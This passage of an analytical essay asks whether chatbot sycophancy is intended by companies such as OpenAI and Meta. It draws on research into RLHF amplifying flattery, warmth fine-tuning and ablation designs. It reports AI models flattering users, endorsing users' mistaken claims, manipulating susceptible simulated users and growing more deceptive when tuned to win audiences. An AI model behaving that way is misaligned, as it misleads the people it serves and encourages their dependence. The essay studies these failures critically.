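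A commenter called Rob on Astral Codex Ten gave what seems to me the best defence of Beer, setting aside the word "purpose". Consultants like Beer met clients who defended a failing system by restating what it was for. Rob's answer was that people who keep a system going when they know its results have in effect accepted those results. Rob compared them to a man who keeps losing outdoor cats to coyotes and replacing them from the shelter, until a neighbour remarks that he seems to be feeding shelter cats to coyotes. Alexander agreed that the maxim makes more sense against people who think good intentions excuse them from changing anything, but doubted that there were many. A company that called the same behaviour unintended each time it came back would be an example of such people.

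The maxim supports only a narrower claim. If an effect persists, and the people in charge know about it and could correct it at a bearable cost but don't, they accept it. This doesn't apply to most of the hospital's failures, because the hospital can't correct them. New York does accept its buses' emissions, but emissions aren't the purpose of running the buses. The claim agrees with the example of the three firms, in which keeping a model was informative only when the harm was known and withdrawal was cheap. HH doesn't meet the conditions, because OpenAI withdrew it within days. The milder sycophancy of GG comes closer, since OpenAI restored that version while its chief executive was complaining about recent updates, but it is unclear whether a better alternative was ready.

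Another commenter, Leah Libresco Sargeant, proposed a test based on the doctrine of double effect for whether a system aims at a bad result or only accepts it. The test asks whether the system would happily switch if it could have the good result without the bad one. A company that would gladly keep its users without flattering them accepts flattery but doesn't aim at it as an end. If flattery is how it keeps them now, it may still be using flattery as a means, and the test alone can't settle whether it is. Alexander liked the test but worried about organisations whose members would answer differently. A charity's board and donors might be glad to help the poor just as much without paying the chief executive, but the chief executive would not. In a chatbot company, the staff responsible for tone and those responsible for growth might disagree in the same way, and the release would show which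 group had prevailed.

### How much weight incentives can bear

Training and selection can produce behaviour that nobody planned, which is the best reason to take incentives seriously when judging intent. If we required evidence that somebody had planned to flatter users, a company could avoid a finding of intent by rewarding clicks, releasing whichever version kept the most users, and making sure that nobody asked why it worked. A reward that predictably leads to flattery should count as at least some evidence of intent if a written instruction to flatter counts as proof.

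Staff also learn from incentives which results the company values. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to four people with access to the company's Slack. Turley wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. A target is better evidence of intent than a figure on a dashboard, because people have to find a way to reach it. By then OpenAI also knew from HH that flattery was one way. The memo would make it difficult to claim that nobody could have seen the risk, though it isn't evidence that the company wanted to use flattery again.

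Every company that sells a chatbot wants people to come back, but these companies don't all behave alike. OpenAI had much the same commercial reasons to keep users when it released HH, when it withdrew HH, and when it replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 with GPT-5, which the Times reporters describe as less validating. An incentive that was present throughout can't by itself explain why the company acted differently in April and August. An explanation also has to include what the company had learned, what it feared and who was making the decision.

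Firms also track many measures at once. Suppose a company follows 20 unrelated measures, and each has a 5 per cent chance of seeming to improve by luck when a new version changes nothing. The chance that at least one seems to improve is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Someone who searches after a scandal for a measure that improved will usually find one. Even a real improvement may not have been the reason for the release. HH did well on return visits and on users' preferences between answers, and it had already passed tests of intelligence and safety, so a manager could have approved it for any of these reasons.

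Return visits are a particularly ambiguous measure. OpenAI says it tracks them because people come back to what is useful, and a company that cared only about its users could track them for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 per cent of cynical companies and 90 per cent of well-meaning ones track return visits, and that a company is initially equally likely to be either. Learning that it tracks them raises the probability that it is cynical from 50 to about 51 per cent.

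A company's choices are more informative when return visits and usefulness diverge. Suppose 80 per cent of cynical companies and 20 per cent of well-meaning ones would knowingly release a version that brings more people back but helps them less. Learning that a company had done so would raise the probability that it is cynical from 50 to 80 per cent. To know that the two had diverged, the company would need a separate measure of usefulness, such as whether people's code ran or whether they still thought the advice was good a month later. Without one, it can't tell whether its users come back because they were helped or because they were flattered, and it has to decide whether to find out.

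## Testing whether the signal caused the behaviour

Someone who accuses a company of training its chatbot to flatter people needs evidence that the signal the company chose produced the flattery. If the company says it was surprised, it needs evidence for a separate claim, that nobody could reasonably have predicted the flattery. An approval reward might have little effect on a model that already flattered people, even if everyone at the company expected the reward to do harm. Researchers have been running relevant experiments since 2023, and two papers from autumn 2026 have weakened the usual explanation, that people's preferences cause the flattery.

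### Whether people reward flattery

An approval reward can teach flattery only if people tend to approve of it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this tendency in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, after finding sycophancy in all five assistants they tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when a user doubted its answer.

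They then took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which paid workers had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the workers' choices when the others were equal. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of those choices. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and the workers also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers optimised answers to score highly on the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

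Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI grader to judge both whether each user's claim deserved agreement and how far each answer agreed with it. They graded about 42,000 examples from three datasets. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed more than the other answer, minus how often it agreed less.

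| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers imagining they had asked | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak. Ties were the most common result in every dataset, and much of the preference comes from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people don't simply teach models to flatter them. The most important exception for a company like OpenAI is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena. Its voters clearly preferred the more agreeable answer when the user had a moral question wrong. They were ordinary users reacting to real chatbots, much like the ChatGPT users whose side-by-side choices OpenAI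 trained on. A developer that collects preferences this way should expect more pressure towards flattery than one that recruits a careful panel.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattery affects the people who receive it. In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 Americans described a real conflict from their past to a chatbot and discussed it over eight rounds. Half got a version that endorsed what they had done, and half got one that disapproved. Those who got the endorsing version felt about 25 per cent more in the right and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more, and said they were about 13 per cent more likely to use it again. These percentages compare average ratings on a seven-point scale.

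The experiment measured people's intention to return, not actual visits. It also had no neutral version, so part of the difference may come from people disliking disapproval rather than liking praise. Still, it suggests that thumbs-up clicks and return visits can be wrong in the same direction, so a developer can't safely use one to check the other.

### From a preference to a habit

A slight preference among users can become a strong habit in a model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In the simplest case, suppose that a share *p* of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake, and that the reward model scores every such answer *d* points above every answer that corrects the mistake. Training with strength *β* then gives a new share *p′*, where

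*p′*/(1 − *p′*) = e^(*βd*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

If *d* is 0.5 and *β* is 4 (both invented values), training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 7.4. A model that agreed with 20 per cent of mistakes before this training would then agree with 65 per cent, while one that started at 1 per cent would reach only 7 per cent. So the sign of *d* determines whether sycophancy rises or falls, but how far it rises also depends on how often the model already agreed with mistakes after earlier training.

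For each of many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. They scored the answers with publicly available reward models and compared the averages, because scores vary from answer to answer. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers produced more sycophancy on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less on the others.

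The check takes few enough resources that a developer could run it before training. It has two main limits. The questions were factual, whereas much flattery concerns people's plans and feelings, and picking the best of several answers only approximates a full training run. Shapira and colleagues also suggest, without having tested it, that sycophancy should be worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake. This is nearly always the case with thumbs-up clicks in a chatbot.

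Other researchers have trained models on signals closer to a business goal. In 2024 Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate the minority who were susceptible. A developer that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou tuned models to win customers, votes or attention from simulated audiences, and found that the models became more deceptive as they got better at winning. Both results depend on how realistically the simulated people behave.

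A model can also become sycophantic without any approval signal. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models, including a 2024 version of GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers. On questions about medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and to about 12 when the user expressed sadness.

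Any fine-tuning might have damaged the models, so the researchers retrained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. This makes it hard to attribute the warm models' problems to fine-tuning itself, although the warm and cold answers may differ in more than warmth. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. This may help explain how OpenAI's tests before the April release could look good even though the model had got worse.

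Ibrahim and colleagues also used a system prompt to ask three unmodified models to be warm. Accuracy fell again, though by less and not as consistently. The system message that one OpenAI employee blamed for the April episode is therefore a plausible contributor, but a less likely main cause.

A developer can introduce the same pressure through written grading rules. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning, using an AI judge to score its answers. The judge's rules emphasised a value such as supportiveness or empathy in some runs and suppressed it in others. After 1,000 training steps, models trained with the value emphasised agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with it suppressed. The researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect. When they picked values at random, some increased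 inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that well-meant rules can produce some sycophancy, but not that they usually do.

### Three models, stage by stage

Most experiments like these start from a model already trained to chat, so they can't show how sycophantic it was before it was trained on people's preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested copies of three small models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) saved at each main stage of training and published by their developers. Each model went through pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes it more likely to write the preferred kind.

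The researchers measured sycophancy in three ways. On 500 mathematical and 500 medical questions, they objected to the model's correct answers, sometimes with an invented citation, and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. In the opinion test, users described their background and views and asked the model to take a side. To test social sycophancy, the researchers gave the model requests for advice and posts about personal conflicts, and counted how often it validated the user, avoided direct guidance or accepted the user's framing. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers at each stage.

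| Test | Model | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Facts | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Facts | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
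| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the model's score after fine-tuning was at least 92 per cent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The average change over all nine was only about a quarter of a point. The largest single rise after fine-tuning, 11.7 points for OLMo 3's opinions, came in a last stage of reinforcement learning, where the reward depended on a program checking the answers and not on anyone's approval.

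Yang and colleagues then looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. They recorded the model's internal activity as it gave 450 sycophantic answers and 450 matching non-sycophantic ones, and took the average difference as a "direction" for sycophancy. Adding this direction to the activity of SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 as they wrote made both much more sycophantic. They also measured how strongly samples of the training data activated the direction. Fine-tuning and preference data scored about the same per example in two of the three models. But the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from fine-tuning. Many of these datasets were about personas, with named people and words such as "glad" and "fun".

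These findings are good evidence that sycophancy can be well established before preference training begins, but weaker evidence that preference training does little. The figure of 92 per cent depends partly on counting from zero. In the opinion test, a model with no bias would side with the user half the time, and measured from that baseline, Tülu 3 already had 83 per cent of its later score after fine-tuning. Preference training also affected the models differently, which the averages hide. It raised OLMo 3's score on all three tests and SmolLM3's on none. When OLMo 3 advised people whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, preference training raised the share of answers that validated them from 74 to nearly 88 per cent, while the same share fell for the other two models. The effect of preference training evidently depends on whose preferences the developer uses and how.

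The data analysis also has problems. Adding the direction barely changed OLMo 3's written answers, so the direction may not capture that model's sycophancy well. Counting examples also gives a fine-tuning example the same weight as a preference-training example, although the two kinds of training work differently. In all three models, the answers that preference training rewarded were, on average, more sycophantic by this measure than the ones it penalised. Larger models, which had been through preference training themselves, also wrote much of the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some human preference for flattery may have entered the data that way.

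In the dispute over GPT-4o, neither critics nor a company that blames clicks can now assume that a flattering model learned to flatter from its users' clicks. Pointing to earlier stages of training doesn't help the company, because its own staff chose the fine-tuning examples. Staff can also read those examples before training, whereas they can't tell in advance what a reward will do. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of data may be more responsible than human preferences, and note that developers tend to gain from the engagement while users bear most of the risk. Their contrast between data choices and preferences seems a little too sharp to me, since clicks reach a model only if a developer decides to train on them.

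The study also explains a model's level of sycophancy, whereas the April episode was an increase in it. Fine-tuning might well account for much of the sycophancy in GG, the March version, but it can't by itself explain why HH was more sycophantic than GG unless the update changed the fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues didn't test a reward built from live clicks, and their models were very small by the standards of commercial chatbots.

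### Removing the signal

The most direct way to settle a particular case is to retrain the model without the suspect signal and compare the results. The developer starts from the same saved copy, sets the click reward's weight to zero, and keeps the data and every other setting the same. It then tests both versions on the same conversations, including some in which users seek praise for bad ideas. If the flattery disappears, the reward helped cause it. If the flattery remains, the click reward was not the cause, and investigators should look at the fine-tuning data or the system prompt.

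The comparison is more complicated when changes cause trouble only in combination, as OpenAI says happened in April. Suppose flattery developed as follows (the figures are invented).

| Version | Flattering answers |
|---|---|
| Old model | 10% |
| Old model plus click reward | 12% |
| Old model plus new data | 11% |
| Old model plus both | 30% |

Taking the click reward out of the combined version lowers flattery by 19 points, and taking out the new data lowers it by 18. These falls add up to 37 points, although flattery rose by only 20, because the rise depended on having both changes together. It therefore can't be divided into a share caused by each. So the developer has to test removing each change from the released version as well as adding each one to the old version. With three changes, testing every combination takes eight models.

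A further control would show how the added reward caused the flattery. Clicks might have pushed the model towards flattery, or the new reward might merely have diluted the primary signal that was limiting it. To separate these explanations, the developer could train a third version with the clicks shuffled at random among the answers. The reward would then have the same weight but contain no information about what users like. If that version also flatters people, dilution is enough to explain the problem, and users' tastes had little to do with it. The warmth study used its cold-style models for a similar purpose, keeping the training process the same and changing only the suspected cause.

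Small effects take a lot of testing to detect. With 1,000 separate conversations per version and a flattery rate near 50 per cent, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 2.2 points. A real effect of 4.2 points, the average rise that Yang and colleagues found, would barely stand out from chance. Training runs also vary by chance, so each one needs to be repeated. A change as obvious as the one ChatGPT's users noticed in April 2025 should take much less testing to detect.

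Retraining tests the reward but not the choice of which version to release. Testing that choice would require comparing HH with the other finalists that OpenAI trained for the same update. If all of them flattered people about equally, the problem came from training. If HH stood out, the A/B test also contributed by favouring it.

Only the developer can run most of these tests, since outsiders have neither the saved copies of the model nor the click data. The tests are expensive, but an investigator could start with the cheaper check that Shapira and colleagues used, testing whether the stored reward model scored flattering answers above blunt ones. OpenAI's two posts on the episode don't report a comparison with a model trained without the click reward, which may be why the company explained the cause so cautiously.

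### What developers could have predicted, and when

By the end of 2023, a competent developer could have known that training on people's approval might produce sycophancy. Ajeya Cotra had suggested in 2021 that models trained on human judgements could learn to produce work that appeals to evaluators but is flawed. Ethan Perez and colleagues had shown in 2022 that models tend to repeat users' views back to them. Sharma and colleagues then found sycophancy in commercial products, including two of OpenAI's models, and published their test questions and code. But their results on how optimisation affected sycophancy were mixed, so a developer could have predicted that it might occur, but not that it definitely would.

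In early 2025 the case for expecting trouble from a click reward was stronger. Williams and colleagues had studied user feedback specifically, and staff at OpenAI had reportedly warned against overusing such signals. A developer could reasonably have expected some increase in flattery unless something else restrained it, but could not have learned from published work how large the increase would be. Some of the best evidence came too late to count against OpenAI's April decisions. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) first reported the warmth results that July, and *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first reported in October that people prefer and trust sycophantic chatbots.

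The paper by Yang and colleagues came later still, so it doesn't support a company's claim that it was surprised. Foresight depends on what people had reason to believe at the time, and most earlier research identified preference training as the likely cause of sycophancy. A developer that knew this research in April 2025 had good reason to worry about an approval reward, even if later work shows that the research overstated the effect of such rewards.

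A developer that adds such a reward today can hardly claim to be surprised that flattery is possible. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call sycophancy "a predictable failure mode" in *Position*, a paper that argues for chatbots optimised for long-term well-being. They argue for this claim rather than testing it, but experiments now largely support it. A developer could still be surprised by how much flattery it gets, because the same kind of training raised sycophancy in OLMo 3 and lowered it in SmolLM3. Before training starts, it can get a fair idea of whether sycophancy will rise or fall by writing flattering and blunt answers to a few hundred typical prompts and checking which ones its reward model prefers.

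## Weighing a disavowal after an incident

Outsiders can rarely run the experiments that would trace a behaviour to its cause, so they usually have to judge a company's denial by what the company publishes and does afterwards. The denial itself is weak evidence, because a company that planned a harmful behaviour has at least as much reason to call it unintended as a company that was surprised by it.

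ChatGPT users disagree about why it is sycophantic. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users in the second half of 2025. Some users called sycophancy a by-product of training on human ratings. Many believed that OpenAI chose it to keep people engaged and subscribing. The researchers read and coded forum posts rather than polling users, so they can't say how large each group was. Their keyword count found the training explanation in about 0.05 per cent of the discussion, but they give no matching count for the business explanation.

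One user cited a system prompt, supposedly GPT-4o's, as evidence of a business decision. The prompt told the model to match the user's tone and mood. If it was genuine, OpenAI wanted the model to adapt its manner to each person, but that is different from wanting it to praise bad ideas.

### Six questions to ask

| Question | Answer that supports the disavowal | Why the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
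| Did the company speak before the public complained? | Yes, when it could have stayed quiet | Users may notice a fault before an honest company does |
| Does it name a cause? | Yes, in enough detail for others to check | It can explain the mechanism and leave out its reasons for choosing the signal |
| Did the repair cost it usage or money? | Yes, and it bore the loss | Keeping the behaviour might have cost even more |
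| Did it change the training signal? | Yes, it removed or outweighed the signal | An honest company may need a quick patch first |
| Did the behaviour return? | No | A habit can survive in training data after its cause has gone |
| Had the company ever counted the behaviour as a success? | No | Staff may celebrate growth without knowing what produced it |

The questions that usually deserve the most weight are what the company gave up to fix the behaviour and whether it changed the training signal. A company that wanted flattery because it brought people back gives up something it valued by removing it. If it only instructs the model not to flatter, the same training can produce the same habit in the next model.

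### An accident with little commercial motive

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that was almost certainly an accident, which makes it a useful check on the six questions. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1 launched.

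When the habit grew again with GPT-5.4, staff found it was concentrated among people who had selected "Nerdy", one of several ChatGPT personalities. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 per cent of all answers but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other answers. OpenAI then compared training answers to the same problems with and without creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

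OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of goblins increased at nearly the same relative rate without that personality. The company's explanation is that a rewarded habit can spread through later training, especially when developers reuse the model's own answers as fine-tuning examples. It removed the reward, filtered creature words out of the training data and retired the personality.

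OpenAI's account of the cause is about as good as a company's disavowal gets. Its timing was weaker, because OpenAI published the explanation only after Wired had revealed an instruction for its coding model never to talk about goblins, as Roth reported in The Verge. The habit also came back in GPT-5.5, which had started training before staff found the cause, so OpenAI had to suppress it with a written instruction. If an honest company can explain a fault late and see it return, those two facts alone shouldn't count for much against a company accused of something worse.

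The episode also affects what OpenAI can claim in future. It now knows that a reward for one optional personality can change how the model behaves for everyone. If it rewarded a friendly personality and the default model became more flattering, it could hardly say that this kind of effect was unknown.

### What OpenAI repaired after May 2025

OpenAI's statements about the April update came after users had complained, but its May account named a likely cause and called the decision to launch "the wrong call". OpenAI also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped HH. The best evidence that the rule works would be a launch it had stopped, but companies seldom announce the models they decide not to release.

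OpenAI also changed what it rewarded. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with GPT-5 in August, acknowledges that system prompts have less effect than changes to post-training. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore scored answers for sycophancy in realistic conversations and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent among paying ones.

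OpenAI has been less clear about what happened to the thumbs-up reward. In April it promised to revise its use of feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily. The system card's section on sycophancy doesn't mention the reward, so OpenAI may have removed it, reduced its weight, or kept it but outweighed it with the new penalty.

OpenAI continued to use user approval elsewhere. GPT-5 came with a router, software that decides which of several models should answer a question. OpenAI trains the router continuously on several signals, including how often users prefer an answer and how often answers are correct. This is less risky than rewarding a model's wording directly, because the router can only choose among models that OpenAI has already trained to flatter less. But it means that OpenAI responded to the April incident by limiting the influence of users' preferences while continuing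 to train on them.

Independent tests support the claim that GPT-5 was better. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had another AI model play a user drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience. Research assistants copied its messages into the ordinary ChatGPT interface for 20 turns and graded the replies. Over 14 conversations with each model, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5, weighted by severity. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn and was more likely to flatter the user than to push back. The sample was small and the human graders agreed only moderately, but the main results held whichever grader the researchers used.

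A single test result, good or bad, can quickly go out of date, which makes it harder to say whether a behaviour has returned. Kirgis and colleagues also tested GPT-5 through the API, the connection that software developers use, and compared their results with another benchmark's from two months earlier. In mid-August 2025 bad behaviour had outweighed good by about ten to one. By early October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name was the same. On 3 October OpenAI had released an update that, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*, cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 per cent. That might explain the reversal, but the researchers couldn't see what had changed.

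### Bringing GPT-4o back

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o shows how much it was prepared to lose by reducing flattery. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that when GPT-5 replaced the older model in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost something they were attached to, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days (Fortune, 2025). Only paying subscribers got it back. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, Altman conceded that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities.

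OpenAI's system card, published on 7 August, had already reported that GPT-4o was nearly three times as sycophantic as the model replacing it. So when the company brought GPT-4o back in August, it could no longer say, as it could in April, that it had no sycophancy test.

OpenAI had reasons besides keeping subscribers. It later explained that some paying users had needed more time to move work such as developing creative ideas to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth (OpenAI, 2026). GPT-5 remained the default, so people had to choose the older model. But those most attached to a validating chatbot may include some of the people it harms. Altman said in a livestream that October that GPT-4o was harming some users, according to the Wall Street Journal article in To Vima. He still promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for the time being.

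OpenAI also made GPT-5 itself warmer that August. A user copied the company's notice into *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its developer forum. In the notice, OpenAI promised touches such as "Good question" and "Great start" without flattery, and said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. How reassuring that is depends on what the tests counted. If they treated "Good question" as politeness, they would show no rise even if the model said it about every question.

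In October OpenAI pursued both user safety and growth. It released the update for users in distress, and the same month Turley declared the "Code Orange", with its goal of 5 per cent more daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he cited "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", and that customers could by then choose a "friendly" or "quirky" personality.

OpenAI had promised a choice of personalities in April, as a remedy for sycophancy, so they weren't simply a response to that pressure. They give people some control. But the warmth experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a friendlier style can make a model agree with users' mistakes more often, which a user who picks "friendly" has not asked for.

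OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It announced that it was doing so because newer models now had the qualities people had missed and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage understates the demand, since only subscribers could use the model and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials in internal meetings had also cited the difficulty of containing the model's potential for harm. This reason reflects better on OpenAI than the announced reasons, but a company facing lawsuits over the model might prefer not to publicise it. The retirement was incomplete, because developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

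The record on the last of the six questions is mixed. People involved in GPT-4o's training told the Journal, in the article that To Vima reprinted, that staff credited the model with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. So OpenAI counted the model as a success, though this doesn't show that anyone there counted the flattery as one. OpenAI's later conduct fits a company that didn't want flattery as extreme as HH's but would supply a milder form when paying customers demanded it.

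### Facebook's ranking change of 2018

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to trace a similar case from launch to the decision about a repair. The case was a change to Facebook's News Feed, the personalised list of posts each user sees. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that Facebook would promote "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family for the sake of people's well-being. He expected time spent on the site to fall.

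Training videos and memos gave a second reason, which was that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. The company's new measure gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a significant comment, with multipliers that depended on how the people were connected. Without the multipliers, a post with 100 likes would score 100 points, while one with 10 likes and 10 long, angry comments would score 310.

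Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users in tests. Facebook had publicly given up one kind of engagement while trying to preserve another, much as OpenAI later played down time spent but kept tracking return visits.

Facebook's data scientists soon found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 per cent. The researchers called such results "unhealthy side effects", and a former employee, James Barnes, said that the company had hoped to bring people closer together and hadn't understood how the change might backfire. It is believable that Facebook didn't intend these effects when it launched the change.

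It poorly describes what came later. Staff proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Early tests on civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, wrote in a meeting summary that April that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea more widely but wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff" with the interaction measure. Hagey and Horwitz rely on her summary, and Facebook did adopt part of the proposal. But by then the company knew about the harm and was weighing it against engagement, so its original good intentions no longer explained why the harm continued.

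### Meta's rules for chatbots

Meta later disowned something it had put in writing. Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (Horwitz, 2025) revealed a document of more than 200 pages defining what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. It permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist.

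Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them in August 2025. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited sexualised content about minors. A large company can have contradictory rules, and the document included a warning that acceptable answers weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable". But Stone didn't explain in his published remarks how the error got past so many reviewers. The rules also limited how a chatbot could describe children under 13, which suggests someone had thought about what to allow.

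Meta couldn't argue, as OpenAI could, that training had produced behaviour nobody wrote down, because the problem was a written rule. The remaining question was whether that rule reflected what Meta's leaders wanted.

Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports, based on 2024 messages made public in a New Mexico court case, that safety staff objected to romantic chatbots involving minors. According to a meeting summary, Zuckerberg wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed". Two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls and that colleagues were working on romance chatbots that people under 18 could use.

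The evidence against Meta has limits. The filing contains no messages from Zuckerberg, and another employee relayed that he wanted explicit conversations blocked for at least younger teenagers. Stone accused the state of cherry-picking documents. No one in the reported messages approves romantic conversations with young children. But for teenagers, allowing romance while forbidding explicit sex seems close to what the leadership had reportedly decided, so "erroneous" is hard to accept as a full explanation. Meta withdrew its AI companions from teenagers in January 2026, and New Mexico later won a jury trial against the company under consumer protection law, as Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026) notes.

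### Whether harsh judgements discourage candour

Companies might respond to this kind of scrutiny by saying and writing less. OpenAI disclosed several of the facts that count against it in its own May 2025 account, including its decision to override the testers. If critics treat every admission as proof of guilt, the next company may publish two vague paragraphs and tell its staff not to raise doubts in Slack. Companies may also stop writing rules for their models after seeing a rival's rules cause a scandal. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, found it understandable but frustrating that Meta's rules had been confidential, because such documents are among the best descriptions of how these systems should behave.

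The strength of this objection depends on whether a company does better by staying silent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company loses 3 points of reputation if it gives a candid account and 10 if it stays silent and is caught. If the chance of being caught is 20 per cent, the expected loss from silence is 2 points, and the company will keep quiet. If leaks, lawsuits and independent tests raise the chance to 40 per cent, the expected loss rises to 4 and candour becomes the better choice. Critics can also make candour the better choice at 20 per cent by being gentler with companies that explain themselves, so that a candid account loses them less than 2 points.

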